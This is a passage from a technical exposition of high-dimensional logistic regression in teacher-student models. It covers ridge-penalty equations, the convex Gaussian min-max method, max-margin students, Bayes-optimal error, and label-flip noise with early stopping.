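with λ scaled as for the linear unit. The penalty grows without limit as the weights get longer, so a minimum exists on every sample, separable or not, and strict convexity makes it unique. Comparing the minimum with zero weights gives a crude bound on its length. At w = 0 the total is n ln 2, and the minimum cannot be higher, so ½λdQ² ≤ n ln 2. Hence Q is at most √(2α ln 2/λ).

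When the ridge penalty λ is very large, the weights stay close to zero, where every yᵢxᵢ has the same coefficient in the loss gradient. The student is then a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, which is the averaging student. When λ goes to zero, the student becomes the MLE if there is one, and otherwise the maximum-margin student. Neither limit always has the lower test error. For a teacher of norm √5 at the separability threshold, α ≈ 3.07, averaging has a test error of 29.9% and the vanishing penalty 32.5%. At α = 5, averaging has 27.5% and the vanishing penalty 26.5%.

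### The ridge equations

Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi (2019), in *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, calculated everything between these ends. As for the MLE, each fitted weight is m times the teacher's weight plus independent normal noise, and v is the value that the student's weighted sum b takes once the example is in the training set. In the notation used for the MLE, their equations are

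s² = α² E[ (τℓ′(v))² ],

E[ a ℓ′(v) ] = −λ m R²/α,

E[ 1/(1 + τℓ″(v)) ] = 1 − (1 − λτ)/α.

At λ = 0 the equations reduce to those of Sur and Candès. The term λmR²/α appears because, at the minimum, the examples' pulls in the teacher's direction no longer cancel but balance the penalty, which pulls the student's weights towards zero. The factor 1 − λτ appears because the leverages now add up to d(1 − λτ), an effective number of weights, instead of d. Taheri and colleagues proved that λτ is always below 1, so this number is positive, and that the equations have exactly one solution for a broad class of convex losses.

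Salehi and colleagues divide the training loss by n, so their λ equals the one used here divided by α. They ran 100 simulations with 250 inputs and R = 1, and the averages closely matched the theory. A larger λ lowered both the multiple m and the noise. At each α they tried, one value of λ brought the student's weights closest to the teacher's.

### Replacing a random matrix with two random vectors

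Their proof uses the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, a sharpened form of an inequality that Yehoram Gordon published in 1985. Much of the work on penalised fits after 2018 relies on this theorem.

1. **Write the fit as a min-max problem.** Treat the weighted sums on the n examples as separate variables and enforce their definition with a vector of n multipliers, **p**. The minimisation over w then contains the term **p**ᵀXw, where X is the n × d matrix of inputs, and a maximisation over **p**.

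2. **Separate the labels from the noise.** The labels depend on X, which the theorem doesn't allow. But they depend only on the part of X along the teacher's weights, and the perpendicular part, G, is independent of them.

3. **Swap the matrix for two vectors.** Replace **p**ᵀGw by |w|·**g**ᵀ**p** + |**p**|·**h**ᵀw, where **g** and **h** are vectors of n and d independent standard normal numbers. The simplified problem has almost the same optimal value. The probability that the original value strays from a number μ by more than t is at most twice the probability that the simplified value strays that far.

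4. **Optimise over directions.** In the simplified problem only the lengths of the vectors and a few inner products matter. Solving for the best directions leaves an optimisation over a handful of scalars, six for a general penalty. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the equations, and for a ridge penalty three of the unknowns can be eliminated.

If keeping w away from the predicted overlap and norm clearly raises the optimal value of the simplified problem, the theorem also implies that the minimizer of the original problem has an overlap and norm close to the predicted values, with probability tending to one.

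Gordon's inequality alone bounds the original value from one side. The bound from the other side requires a problem that is convex in w and concave in **p**, so the method applies to logistic regression but not to a tanh unit with squared error. *Asymptotic Errors for Teacher-Student Convex Generalized Linear Models* (Gerbelot, Abbara and Krzakala, 2020) proved the corresponding formulas by following a message-passing algorithm to the minimum, as Sur and Candès had done for the MLE. The proof covers every convex loss that is a sum over examples and every convex penalty that is a sum over weights.

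### Maximum margin below the separability threshold

The min-max comparison also gives the student that the penalised fit approaches when λ vanishes on separable data. Take a student with weights of length one and overlap r. On an example, the label times the student's weighted sum is distributed as rV + √(1 − r²)Z, with V the label times the input's coordinate along the teacher, as in the threshold formula. To reach a margin κ everywhere, the student has to make up the shortfall on every example below κ. The comparison shows that the perpendicular weights can make up shortfalls whose squares sum to d(1 − r²). A margin κ is therefore attainable if, for some r,

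α E[ ((κ − rV − √(1 − r²) Z)₊)² ] ≤ 1 − r².

The maximum-margin student has the overlap r at which κ is largest. Setting κ = 0 and dividing by 1 − r² recovers the separability threshold. Montanari, Ruan and colleagues analysed this student in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (2019), using a proof closely related to the one for ridge penalties.

For R = √5, solving the condition gives a margin of 0.64 and an overlap of 0.49 at α = 1, and a margin of 0.22 and an overlap of 0.60 at α = 2. At the threshold, α = 3.07, the margin reaches zero and the max-margin direction coincides with that of the MLE. The classification error is 37.3% at α = 1, 34.3% at α = 2 and 32.5% at the threshold. The error does not peak at the threshold, but its slope changes there. It falls by about 1.3 points per unit of α just below the threshold, and by 3.1 points per unit on average between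 the threshold and α = 5.

### Where the double-descent peak comes from

The bend can turn into a peak if the student's inputs change with the dimension. Zeyu Deng, Abla Kammoun and Christos Thrampoulidis, in *A model of double descent for high-dimensional binary linear classification* (2019), kept the number of examples n fixed and let the student use only p of the teacher's inputs. Adding inputs lowers the sample ratio n/p, which raises the test error, but it also reveals more of the teacher's weighted sum, which reduces the error. If the teacher's weights are spread evenly, the student's overlap with the full teacher is proportional to r√p, where r is the overlap on the inputs the student uses.

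For R = √5, r falls on average like p^(−0.52) between α = 5 and the threshold, and most steeply near the threshold, so extra inputs reduce the test error little or increase it. Just past the threshold, r falls only like p^(−0.2), which is slower than the factor √p grows. The test error therefore rises towards the threshold and falls after it. The seen part of the teacher's norm also grows with p, which makes extra inputs slightly more useful on both sides of the threshold. Ganesh Kini and Thrampoulidis found the same shape for squared loss in *Analytic study of double descent in binary classification* (2020), where the peak is at n = p, as it is for the linear unit.

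So a finite teacher norm alone doesn't produce a peak in logistic regression when R is fixed and the student sees all the inputs, but squared loss does, as in the linear fit to threshold labels.

### The Bayes-optimal equation and the algorithm that reaches it

The lowest possible error serves as a yardstick for the penalty. Suppose that the teacher's weights come from a normal distribution and have length R. Let r be the overlap between the teacher and the average of all plausible weight vectors. On a new input, this average vector gives a weighted sum ω, and the part of the teacher's sum that remains unknown is normal with variance R²(1 − r²). The probability of the label +1 is then

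P(ω) = E[ σ(ω + R√(1 − r²) z) ].

The Bayes-optimal overlap solves

r²/(1 − r²) = α R² E[ P′(ω)² / (P(ω)(1 − P(ω))) ],

where ω is normal with standard deviation rR. The expectation is the Fisher information that one label carries about the weighted sum, so the equation balances what is known about the teacher against what α labels per dimension reveal. With a threshold teacher it becomes the 1990 saddle-point equation for the Gibbs student, whose overlap is r².

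Barbier and colleagues proved the general form, which covers other output functions and other distributions of the teacher's weights. They first derived the limit of the log-probability of the labels as a maximum over one scalar and a minimum over another, then obtained the overlap from the maximiser. The inputs can have any independent entries with mean zero and variance one, normal or not. The overlap formula holds wherever the maximiser is unique.

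Their companion result concerns generalised approximate message passing, which is related to the algorithm in Sur and Candès's proof. Each example now pulls on its weighted sum with strength P′/P if its label is +1 and −P′/(1 − P) if its label is −1. Each round also shrinks the weights according to the distribution of the teacher's weights.

In the proportional limit, each round of the algorithm substitutes the current r into the right side of the Bayes-optimal equation and takes the left side as the new r. With R = √5 and α = 5, starting from r = 0, the first round gives r = 0.816, which is exactly the averaging student's overlap. Later rounds converge to r = 0.864, which gives a classification error of 25.9%. The algorithm is optimal whenever the iteration ends at the maximiser. For a threshold teacher with normal weights, it does so at every α. With binary weights, it fails to do so when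 α is between the jump and the end of the metastable state.

### Which penalty minimises the error

The same assumption about the teacher suggests a value for λ. If each of the d weights is normal with variance R²/d, the negative logarithm of a weight vector's plausibility is the logistic loss plus d|w|²/(2R²). The most probable student is therefore the ridge fit with

λ = 1/R²,

or 1/(αR²) in Salehi and colleagues' scaling. Weaker teachers need stronger penalties, because their labels say less and the prior knowledge that weights are short counts for more.

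Setting λ = 1/R² doesn't minimise the test error. The best classifier uses the mean of the posterior over weight vectors, while the penalised fit gives the posterior's mode. The two agree when labels are noisy and the posterior is nearly normal, but they differ when labels are reliable, because the posterior is then skewed. For a threshold teacher, 1/R² is zero and the mode is the maximum-margin student, whose error exceeds the Bayes-optimal error by 13% at large α.

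The best λ can be worked out for small α. With few examples, the inputs are nearly perpendicular, and every training example ends up with the same fitted sum v, given by λv = σ(−v). To lowest order the overlap is ν√α whatever the penalty, where ν = E[yu] as for the averaging student. The next order in α depends on how fast the pull of an example weakens when the student already leans towards its label. For the ridge student, the pull σ(−v) falls by a fraction σ(v)/(1 + vσ(v)) per unit of its own weighted sum, and for the Bayes-optimal method by ν/R per unit of ω. The student's sums are v/(νR) times as large as the Bayes-optimal ones. Equating the two rates gives

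v σ(v) = ν²/(1 − ν²).

Squared loss, treated in the same way, gives λ = 1/ν² − 1. That agrees with the best penalty that Taheri and colleagues found for squared loss in closed form, which is the same at every α. For the logistic loss, solving for v and then for λ gives:

| R | Most probable student, λ = 1/R² | Lowest error at small α, logistic loss | Lowest error at every α, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
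| 0.5 | 4.00 | 4.22 | 16.9 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 4.86 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Threshold teacher | 0 | 0.06 | 0.57 |

A ridge penalty of 1/R² works well for weak teachers but is too small for strong ones, by a factor of nearly three at R = 5. At small R, the penalties for squared loss are about four times as large as those for logistic loss, because the logistic loss has only a quarter of the squared loss's curvature near zero.

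At the other end, when α is large, a simple formula gives the student's direction for any λ. Along the teacher, the data and the penalty balance when Q(αE[σ′(Qu)] + λ) = αν/2. The same bracket divides the noise in the perpendicular weights. Combining the two,

(1 − r²)/r² ≈ 4 E[ (Y − σ(Qu))² ] / (αν²),

where Y is the label written as 0 or 1. The penalty affects the direction only through the mean squared error of the student's probabilities. For a teacher of finite norm, that error is lowest at Q = R and flat around it. A fixed λ moves Q by an amount of order 1/α, which changes the squared angle by a relative amount of order 1/α² only. With plenty of data, then, almost any moderate penalty is as good as none.

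For a threshold teacher, by contrast, the best student norm is infinite, but a fixed λ keeps Q down to about (0.66 α/λ)^(1/3). The error is then about 0.34 λ^(1/6) α^(−2/3), which falls more slowly than the maximum-margin student's 1/α. This explains why Aubin and colleagues found that a fixed λ misses the optimal rate, and that the best λ for logistic regression falls to zero as α grows.

### How close a tuned penalty comes to the optimum

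Aubin and colleagues found that logistic regression on a threshold teacher's labels, with λ tuned at each α, comes within roughly 10⁻⁵ of the Bayes-optimal error. Least squares stays far from the optimum even with its best penalty, because its error falls only as α^(−1/2). Tuning λ for the hinge loss of support vector machines barely improves on the maximum-margin student.

The logistic loss seems to do so well because examples pull on the student almost as they would under the Bayes-optimal method. For a threshold teacher, few examples and λ = 0.06, with ω measured in units of the teacher's norm, the Bayes-optimal pull at ω = −1, where the label is unexpected, is 1.91 times as strong as for an undecided example. At ω = 1 it is 0.36 times as strong. The ridge student's ratios are 1.87 and 0.34. Least squares pulls back on examples that it classifies too confidently, which the Bayes-optimal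 method never does.

Aubin and colleagues also constructed a loss and a penalty that, when minimised together, give exactly the Bayes-optimal error. Both depend on α and on the distribution that generates the teacher. The construction could improve on tuned logistic regression by only 10⁻⁵ here, so the result is more important as proof that a single optimisation can replace an average over all plausible teachers.

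This closeness depends on the student having the right form. Aubin and colleagues found that logistic regression performed very poorly when the labels depended on whether the teacher's weighted sum lay inside an interval.

At finite R, Taheri and colleagues derived a floor under the error of every ridge-penalised fit with a convex loss. The floor has a closed form that is slightly lower than the exact one. In the notation used here, least squares with its best penalty reaches

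r² = [ 1 + αc − √((1 + αc)² − 4αc²) ] / (2c), with c = ν²,

and no convex loss can exceed the same expression with c = R²F/(1 + R²F), where F = E[σ′(Ru)]. The two values of c are nearly equal for weak teachers. At R = 1 they are 0.1708 and 0.1712, and tuned least squares has a misalignment (1 − r²)/r² at most 1.003 times the lowest possible. At R = 10 the factor can reach 2.442.

The norm of √5 from the earlier examples lies between these cases. The equivalent probit norm turns the overlaps into classification errors, in per cent:

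| α | Logistic, vanishing penalty | Averaging (very large penalty) | Least squares, best penalty | Floor for convex losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.3 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 35.0 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 32.2 | 31.0 | 30.7 |
| 3.07 (threshold) | 32.5 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 28.2 |
| 5 | 26.5 | 27.5 | 26.0 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 23.6 | 24.8 | 23.6 | 23.4 |

Logistic regression with the best ridge penalty has a test error no higher than those in the first two columns and no lower than that in the last. Near the separability threshold, a penalty can lower the error by about four percentage points, but at α = 10 it hardly helps. The error with the best penalty also changes smoothly through the threshold. At this norm, the student's loss function matters little if λ is tuned.

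The choice of loss function matters more for stronger teachers. Taheri and colleagues simulated the best convex loss for R = 10 with 100 inputs and 50 trials. In theory, this loss reduces the misalignment to 0.87 times that of tuned least squares at α = 2 and to 0.57 times at α = 8. The simulations gave 0.90 and 0.64, so the gain at this size was smaller than predicted.

Tuning λ also helps outside the teacher-student setting. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic probes, which are classifiers that detect a concept such as sarcasm from a language model's internal activations. The activations have thousands of components, and there are often no more labelled examples than components. Across six models and six data sets, choosing λ on held-out examples raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points over a fixed penalty equivalent to λ = 1/d in the scaling used here, which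 is almost no penalty. With λ tuned, the learned directions also varied less when a fifth of the data was left out. The theory suggests this, because two students trained on independent samples have an overlap of about r² with each other, so a penalty that brings each one closer to the teacher also brings them closer to each other.

### Why general error bounds miss the 1/α decay

Statistical learning theory offers bounds that require no knowledge of the teacher. Aubin and colleagues compared two of them with the exact errors for a threshold teacher. One is based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension and the other on Rademacher complexity, both measures of how flexibly a class of models can fit labels. Both bounds decay as α^(−1/2), while the true error decays as 1/α. The bounds hold for all weight vectors at once, and for some vectors the gap between training and test error is of order α^(−1/2),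 so no bound of this kind can decay faster.

A bound designed for maximum-margin students does worse. It is proportional to the length of the weights when they are scaled so that the smallest margin is one. That length grows in proportion to α because more examples lie close to the hyperplane. The bound is about 4√α, so it increases with more data. At α = 100 it is 40, while the actual error is 0.005.

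### The penalty for accurate probabilities

Clarté and colleagues recommend a suitable penalty to counter overconfidence, and the small-α limit gives the required strength. In that limit, the student's norm is v√α. Its probabilities are accurate if the true fraction of positive labels at weighted sum b is 1/2 + b/4, since the sigmoid's slope at zero is 1/4. This requires v = 2ν². Substituting this into λv = σ(−v) gives λ = 1.22 at R = 1, 0.22 at R = 5 and 0.17 for a threshold teacher.

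The penalties that minimised the error were 1.18, 0.11 and 0.06. A student tuned for classification is thus slightly overconfident when the teacher is weak and clearly overconfident when it is strong. The prior value 1/R² is smaller still and makes the student more overconfident, even though it comes from the correct distribution of the teacher's weights. This is because the student uses only the most probable weight vector, whereas averaging over the plausible ones would bring its probabilities closer to one half.

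When α is large and R is finite, the same λ gives the best direction and the lowest squared error of the probabilities. In intermediate cases, λ has to set both the direction and the norm of the weights, which forces a compromise. Tuning λ for classification error and then rescaling the weights on held-out data avoids this.

### Penalties on the outputs

Practitioners also penalise the student's outputs instead of its weights. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, studied losses of the form

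(1 − ε) log(1 + e^(−z)) + ε f(z), with z = y w·x,

where f is convex and symmetric. Label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened labels, is the case f(z) = log(2 + 2 cosh z). For any ε above zero, the loss on a single example has its minimum at a finite z. Training then gathers the weighted sums around this target instead of pushing them to infinity. For normally distributed data, and for any data if the loss is quadratic, Beck and colleagues proved that the student ends up in the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant, which separates the class means most widely relative to the spread within the classes. The form and strength of the penalty affect the norm but hardly the direction.

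In this model, the data form two clusters, one for each label, with noise perpendicular to the line between them. The critical sample ratio is Cover's α = 2 without a penalty, and an output penalty lowers it to α = 1. Between the two values, a weak penalty produces grokking, in which the student begins to generalise only long after it has fitted the training data.

For a logistic teacher, the limit of a strong output penalty is easy to calculate, because the loss becomes quadratic as ε approaches 1. The student is then the unpenalised least-squares fit, whose misalignment for α > 1 is

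(1 − r²)/r² = (1/ν² − 1)/(α − 1).

At R = √5 this gives a classification error of 29.3% at the separability threshold, 3.2 percentage points lower than a logistic fit with a vanishing ridge penalty. At α = 5 the error is 26.3%. But the formula diverges at α = 1, where the error rises to 50%. An output penalty limits the student's weighted sums only on the training inputs, and near α = 1 even moderate sums can require very large weights. A ridge penalty limits the weights directly, and when it is tuned the error has no such peak.

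## Label noise that does not fade away from the boundary

A finite teacher norm makes labels unreliable only near the teacher's hyperplane. Real labelling mistakes can also occur far from it, because an annotator may press the wrong key as often on easy inputs as on hard ones. The standard model of such mistakes, called random classification noise, flips each label of a threshold teacher with a fixed probability η, wherever the input lies. According to *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026), Angluin and Laird introduced this model.

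A student at angle θ to the teacher disagrees with the unflipped labels on a fraction θ/π of inputs. On new flipped labels its error is

η + (1 − 2η) θ/π,

a relation that *On-line learning of non-monotonic rules by simple perceptron* also uses. The noise floor is therefore η, and the excess error is proportional to the angle.

### The separability threshold with flips

Candès and Sur's threshold, the minimum over t of E[((tV − Z)₊)²], still applies, because it requires only that the labels depend on the inputs through the teacher's weighted sum. Tang and Ye's general theorem also requires the logarithm of a label's probability to be concave, which fails with flips because the probability levels off at η instead of zero. That condition matters only for a student that fits the flip model itself, since the logistic loss has a minimum whenever the sample overlaps, regardless of how the labels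 were produced.

For a threshold teacher with flips, V equals |u| with probability 1 − η and −|u| with probability η. The pair (u, Z) is a standard normal point in the plane, and tu − Z is its projection onto a fixed direction, multiplied by √(1 + t²). Write t = −cot ψ, s = sin ψ and c = cos ψ, so that the multiplier is 1/s. The region where both u and tu − Z are positive is a wedge of angle ψ. Integrating the squared projection over it gives (ψ − sc)/(2π), and the region with u negative contributes the rest of the half-plane's total of 1/2. Weighting the two by 1 − η and η gives

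1/α = min over ψ of [ (1 − 2η)(ψ − sc)/π + η ] / s².

At η = 1/2 only 1/(2s²) remains, and its minimum of 1/2 gives Cover's threshold, α = 2. *Multifractal analysis of perceptron learning with errors* points out that flipping half of the teacher's outputs leaves random labels, so the threshold must be Cover's. At η = 0 the expression goes to zero as ψ goes to zero, so the sample is separable at every α.

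Setting the derivative to zero simplifies the formula to

tan ψ − ψ = πη/(1 − 2η), 1/α = η + (1 − 2η) ψ/π.

The right-hand side of the second equation is the error formula with ψ in place of θ. As α falls to the threshold, the angle between the logistic fit and the teacher approaches ψ, because the overlap there is |t|/√(1 + t²) = cos ψ. The fit's error on new labels at the threshold is therefore exactly 1/α. The same identity holds for a logistic teacher. At R = √5, the threshold of 3.07 gives an error of 32.6%, close to the 32.5% from the probit approximation.

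| Flip rate η | Threshold α | Angle at the threshold | Error on new labels there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 14.8 | 12° | 6.8% |
| 0.01 | 6.7 | 26° | 14.9% |
| 0.05 | 3.8 | 42° | 26.2% |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 53° | 33.4% |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 65° | 41.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 90° | 50% |

As η approaches 0, the threshold grows only as 1.49 η^(−1/3), so even with one wrong label in a thousand, the logistic fit has a finite minimum at 15 examples per dimension. Flips also keep the threshold bounded as R grows. A logistic teacher of norm 10 has a threshold of 10.1, but flipping 10% of its labels lowers this to about 2.9, and at that flip rate the threshold stays below 3 however large R is.

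### What a small angle costs

The student and teacher disagree on inputs whose typical distance from the teacher's hyperplane is of order θ. For a logistic teacher with small Rθ, choosing the wrong side there adds only about R|u|/2 to the chance of an error. Averaging over the wedges of disagreement gives an excess error of

Rθ²/(4√(2π)) ≈ 0.10 Rθ².

With uniform label flips at rate η, choosing the less likely label for an input raises the expected error on that input by 1 − 2η, no matter how close the input is to the boundary. A small angle between the student's and teacher's weight vectors therefore raises test error much more than it does when the noise fades away from the boundary.

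When logistic regression is fitted to a logistic teacher's labels and α is large, the squared angle is about 1/(αR²E[σ′(Ru)]). The excess error is then 0.32/α at R = √5, and it approaches 1/(4α) for large R, as long as α stays much larger than R.

The logistic fit's angle shrinks as α^(−1/2) under label flips too, but the excess error shrinks only at the same rate. At η = 0.1 and with unlimited data, the student norm settles at about 2.3. No sigmoid that levels off at 1 can match label probabilities of 0.9 on one side of the boundary and 0.1 on the other, so the student is too confident far from the boundary and not confident enough near it. The large-α formula from the ridge theory, which needs no assumption about how the labels arise, gives θ ≈ 1.10/√α and an excess error of 0.28/√α.

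A logistic teacher of norm 5 and a threshold teacher with 10% flips have almost the same noise floor, 10.5% and 10%. At α = 100, the logistic fit's test error is about 0.3 percentage points above the floor for the logistic teacher and 2.8 points above it for the threshold teacher.

| Student, at η = 0.1 | Excess error for large α | At α = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.40/√α | 4.0 points |
| Least squares | 0.31/√α | 3.1 points |
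| Logistic fit | 0.28/√α | 2.8 points |
| Bayes-optimal | 0.73/α | 0.7 points |

The averaging student's excess error is 1/√(2πα) at every flip rate η. Its angle from the teacher, √(π/(2α))/(1 − 2η), grows with η, but the excess error at a given angle shrinks by the factor 1 − 2η, so the two effects cancel. Hsu and Mazumdar cite a bound of the same form by Servedio, in which averaging needs at most order d/((1 − 2η)ε)² examples to reach an angle of order ε. The exact formula for the angle gives the constant, π/2.

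### Early results on noisy teachers

Physicists considered noisy examples from the start. Györgyi and Tishby's *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* examined how thermal noise during learning, which lets the student tolerate some training errors, can improve generalisation. This happens because, as Urbanczik explains, the student with the fewest training errors is not the one that generalises best when labels are noisy. The best temperature depends on both α and the noise level. The replica-symmetric formulas fail at low temperature once no student fits every example.

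An exact solution without replicas came from Rae, Sollich and Coolen, in *On-Line Learning with Restricted Training Sets*. Their student repeatedly picks an example from a fixed set, adds a multiple of label times input to its weights and shrinks the weights slightly. After long training with decay rate γ, it disagrees with the clean teacher on a fraction

arccos( ν/√(ν² + 1/α + γ/2) )/π

of inputs, where ν = E[yu], which for flips is (1 − 2η)√(2/π). Without decay this is the averaging student. Here decay does harm, because it makes the student forget earlier examples, and γ/2 acts like extra noise. Their simulations matched the theory closely.

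Teachers with the same ν give the same learning curve, so different kinds of noise can be compared directly. Rae and colleagues compared flips with random noise on the teacher's weights, which is equivalent to a probit teacher. For this student, weight noise with a noise floor of λ has the same effect as a flip rate of sin²(πλ/2), so a 10% floor is equivalent to 2.4% flips. The effect is smaller because ν weights each label by its distance from the hyperplane, and weight noise causes most of its errors near the hyperplane. At α = 5, averaging disagrees with the clean teacher on 16.3% of inputs when there is no noise, 17.0% with a 10% floor from weight noise, and 19.5% with 10% flips.

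Students that learn from each example only once can do much worse. The classical perceptron rule changes the weights by a fixed step whenever the student gets a label wrong. According to *On-line learning of non-monotonic rules by simple perceptron*, when labels are flipped with probability η, the student's overlap with the teacher levels off at 1 − 2η, no matter how many examples it sees. At η = 0.1, the student still disagrees with the clean teacher on 20% of inputs.

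Gradually shrinking the step size removes this residual error if the inputs are centred on zero. If they are not, flipped labels can also bias the learned direction. *On-line Learning of Dichotomies* (Barkai, Seung and Sompolinsky) corrects this bias by subtracting a suitable vector from each input before the update. In its simulations with 20% of labels flipped, the corrected rule's error approached the 20% floor, while the ordinary rule's error stayed near 32%. The corrected rule's excess error fell as α^(−1/2), compared with 1/α for clean labels.

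### Why convex losses are slow

The slow rate is not particular to the logistic loss. Let ℓ(z) be any smooth convex loss, where z is the label times the student's weighted sum. For large α, the same calculation that gave the angle of the logistic fit gives

θ² ≈ E[ℓ′(z)²] / (α ν² ℓ′(0)²).

The numerator is the mean squared pull of an example, and the denominator measures how strongly the examples near the boundary turn the student back towards the teacher. For a convex loss, a misclassified example pulls at least as hard as one on the boundary. A student aligned with the teacher misclassifies a fraction η of the sample, mostly far from the boundary, so θ is at least √(η/α)/ν. No fixed convex loss improves on the rate α^(−1/2), and at η = 0.1 none has an excess error below 0.13/√α.

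The labels contain enough information for a faster rate. When labels are flipped with probability η, the probability of a positive label jumps from η to 1 − η at the boundary, so the labels on either side locate it precisely. A logistic teacher's label probability passes gradually through one half. Hsu and Mazumdar express this difference as a margin condition, which limits how many inputs have nearly random labels. The fraction of inputs with a label probability within t of one half is about 3.2t/R for a logistic teacher, but with flips it is zero for every t below 1/2 − η.

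Under the flip model, the Bayes-optimal equation gives an angle θ that shrinks as 1/α. The excess error is c/((1 − 2η)α), where c rises from 0.44 without flips to 0.71 as η approaches one half. At η = 0.1 this is 0.73/α. The lowest possible excess error falls as 1/α under both kinds of noise, because with flips it is proportional to θ, while with a logistic teacher it is proportional to θ² but θ shrinks only as α^(−1/2).

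### Using only the examples near the boundary

To reach the faster rate, a practical method has to ignore mistakes far from the boundary. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) gives a three-step method that does this when the teacher's flip rate is known.

1. **Start with averaging.** The averaging student has a small but fixed angle to the teacher after order d/(1 − 2η)² examples.

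2. **Choose a loss on which flips cancel.** The leaky loss charges 1 − η per unit of weighted sum for a wrong prediction and credits η per unit for a correct one. Where student and teacher agree, a flipped example then pulls with weight 1 − η and an unflipped one with weight η in the opposite direction. Since a fraction η of the examples are flipped, the two kinds cancel in total. Only inputs on which they disagree pull the student on average, and they turn it towards the teacher.

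3. **Keep only examples in a band around the student's hyperplane.** The inputs on which student and teacher disagree lie mostly within a distance of order θ, so a band of that width preserves the useful pull. It also discards most of the random pulls from flipped labels.

A rough estimate shows why the band matters. The average pull is of order θ. Without a band, the random pulls add up to order α^(−1/2), so θ stops shrinking once it reaches that order. With a band of width θ, they add up to order √(θ/α), so θ keeps shrinking until it is of order 1/α.

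The method needs about d/((1 − 2η)ε) examples for an excess error of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors and the fixed number of examples used in the first step. Any method needs about this many. The leaky loss is convex, but the lower bound on θ does not apply because the method also discards distant examples, which a convex loss alone cannot do. Other efficient methods had already reached order d/ε for hyperplanes through the origin.

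An intercept makes the task harder. If the teacher gives the rarer label to a fraction p of inputs, the algorithm needs order d/p² additional examples when p exceeds ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid this kind of increase. They proved that, at η = 1/3, methods that use only averages over the data need either at least about √d/p² examples or a number of averages exponential in a power of d. A method with unlimited computing time does not need these extra examples.

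### A stronger penalty, and when to stop training

Label flips reduce ν, and the formulas for the best ridge penalty still apply with the smaller value. Taheri and colleagues proved the squared-loss formula, λ = 1/ν² − 1, for any random label rule. The small-α formula for logistic loss also depends on the labels only through ν.

| Flip rate η | Best λ, squared loss | Best λ at small α, logistic loss |
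|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 3.36 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 8.82 | 2.18 |

With 10% flips (η = 0.1), the best penalty for the logistic loss is nearly five times as large as without flips, so a penalty tuned on clean data will be too weak. The choice of convex loss matters less with flips. Without them, the logistic loss with a suitable penalty does much better than least squares at large α. At η = 0.1 the two have the same rate, and their constants differ by only about 10%.

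Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, followed training from start to finish for a threshold teacher when a fraction of the labels is random, which makes the flip rate half that fraction. Their student is a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training input. In the proportional limit, only two parts of the similarity function matter. The student learns the rule through the linear part and fits individual labels through the remainder. Training to zero error on the noisy labels gives the same classifier as a linear unit with ridge penalty b, where b is the ratio of the remainder to the linear part.

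The best penalty also determines whether early stopping helps. When b = 1/ν² − 1, training to completion gives the lowest test error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time, even though the student has fitted every random label. When b is smaller, the error reaches a minimum and then rises, so early stopping helps. When b is larger, the error falls throughout training but ends above that lowest value. The threshold depends on the flip rate but not on α.

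Boncoraglio and Zdeborová compared this with neural networks trained on 2,800 cat images, 2,800 dog images and 1,400 randomly labelled car images. Small or shallow networks became worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars, but larger and deeper ones did not. At the critical b, the kernel theory reproduces the behaviour of the larger and deeper networks, but it doesn't explain how training would bring a network to that point.

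*Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) studied label flips in a different model of binary classification. Its bound on performance is the smaller of two terms, one present without flips and one that flips add. The second term matters only when the signal is strong, and a penalty improves it but not the first. This evidence is tentative because the paper has no matching bound in the opposite direction.

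### Additive noise on graded outputs

For graded teachers, the corresponding noise is a random number of variance s² added to every output. With a linear unit, the best ridge penalty for squared error depends only on the noise's variance, but the best loss depends on its whole distribution. Taheri and colleagues showed that tuned least squares is optimal among convex losses for normal noise. For Laplace noise, which produces more outliers, the squared error of tuned least squares is at most twice the lowest possible. In one example at α = 8, they predicted that the best loss would give 0.745 times the error of least squares, and simulations with 100 inputs gave 0.744.

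When α is below 1, a tanh student can produce any weighted sum on each training input, but its output never reaches ±1. If noise pushes even one target to ±1 or beyond, the training error keeps falling as the weights grow, and no finite weights minimize it. A ridge penalty or a cap on the weight norm fixes this, as it does for logistic regression on separable data.

The noise is much less harmful when there are many examples. The standard theory for large samples gives a squared error of s²/(2α) against the teacher's noise-free output, the same as for a linear unit and independent of R. The noise affects every output equally, but each example changes the weights in proportion to its residual times the slope of tanh. That slope is about 0.01 at a weighted sum of 3, so noise far from the boundary has little effect on the student's weights.

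Flipped labels also have less effect when a tanh student fits ±1 targets by squared error, because their pull on the student fades in the same way. With unlimited data from a threshold teacher, the best student norm is infinite as long as η is below about 0.14, whereas under the logistic loss it is 2.3 when η = 0.1. Unlike the logistic loss, however, this training loss is not convex.

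## Direction gets easier and norm gets harder: explicit dependence on R, 2023 to 2026

The exact equations hold R and α fixed while n and d grow. A requirement such as n > e^R doesn't appear in that limit, because n eventually exceeds e^R for any fixed R. Chardon and colleagues use this example to explain why they wanted results that hold for every n, d and R at once. Several groups have proved such results since 2023, mostly with unspecified constants. The theorems show how the number of examples has to grow with the teacher's norm R. As R increases, the teacher's direction becomes easier to learn, while its norm becomes harder to learn.

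### Three regimes for the direction

Hsu and Mazumdar asked how many examples any method needs to find the teacher's direction to within a distance ε, measured between unit vectors. Up to logarithmic factors, the answer is

- d/(R²ε²) when R is below about 1;
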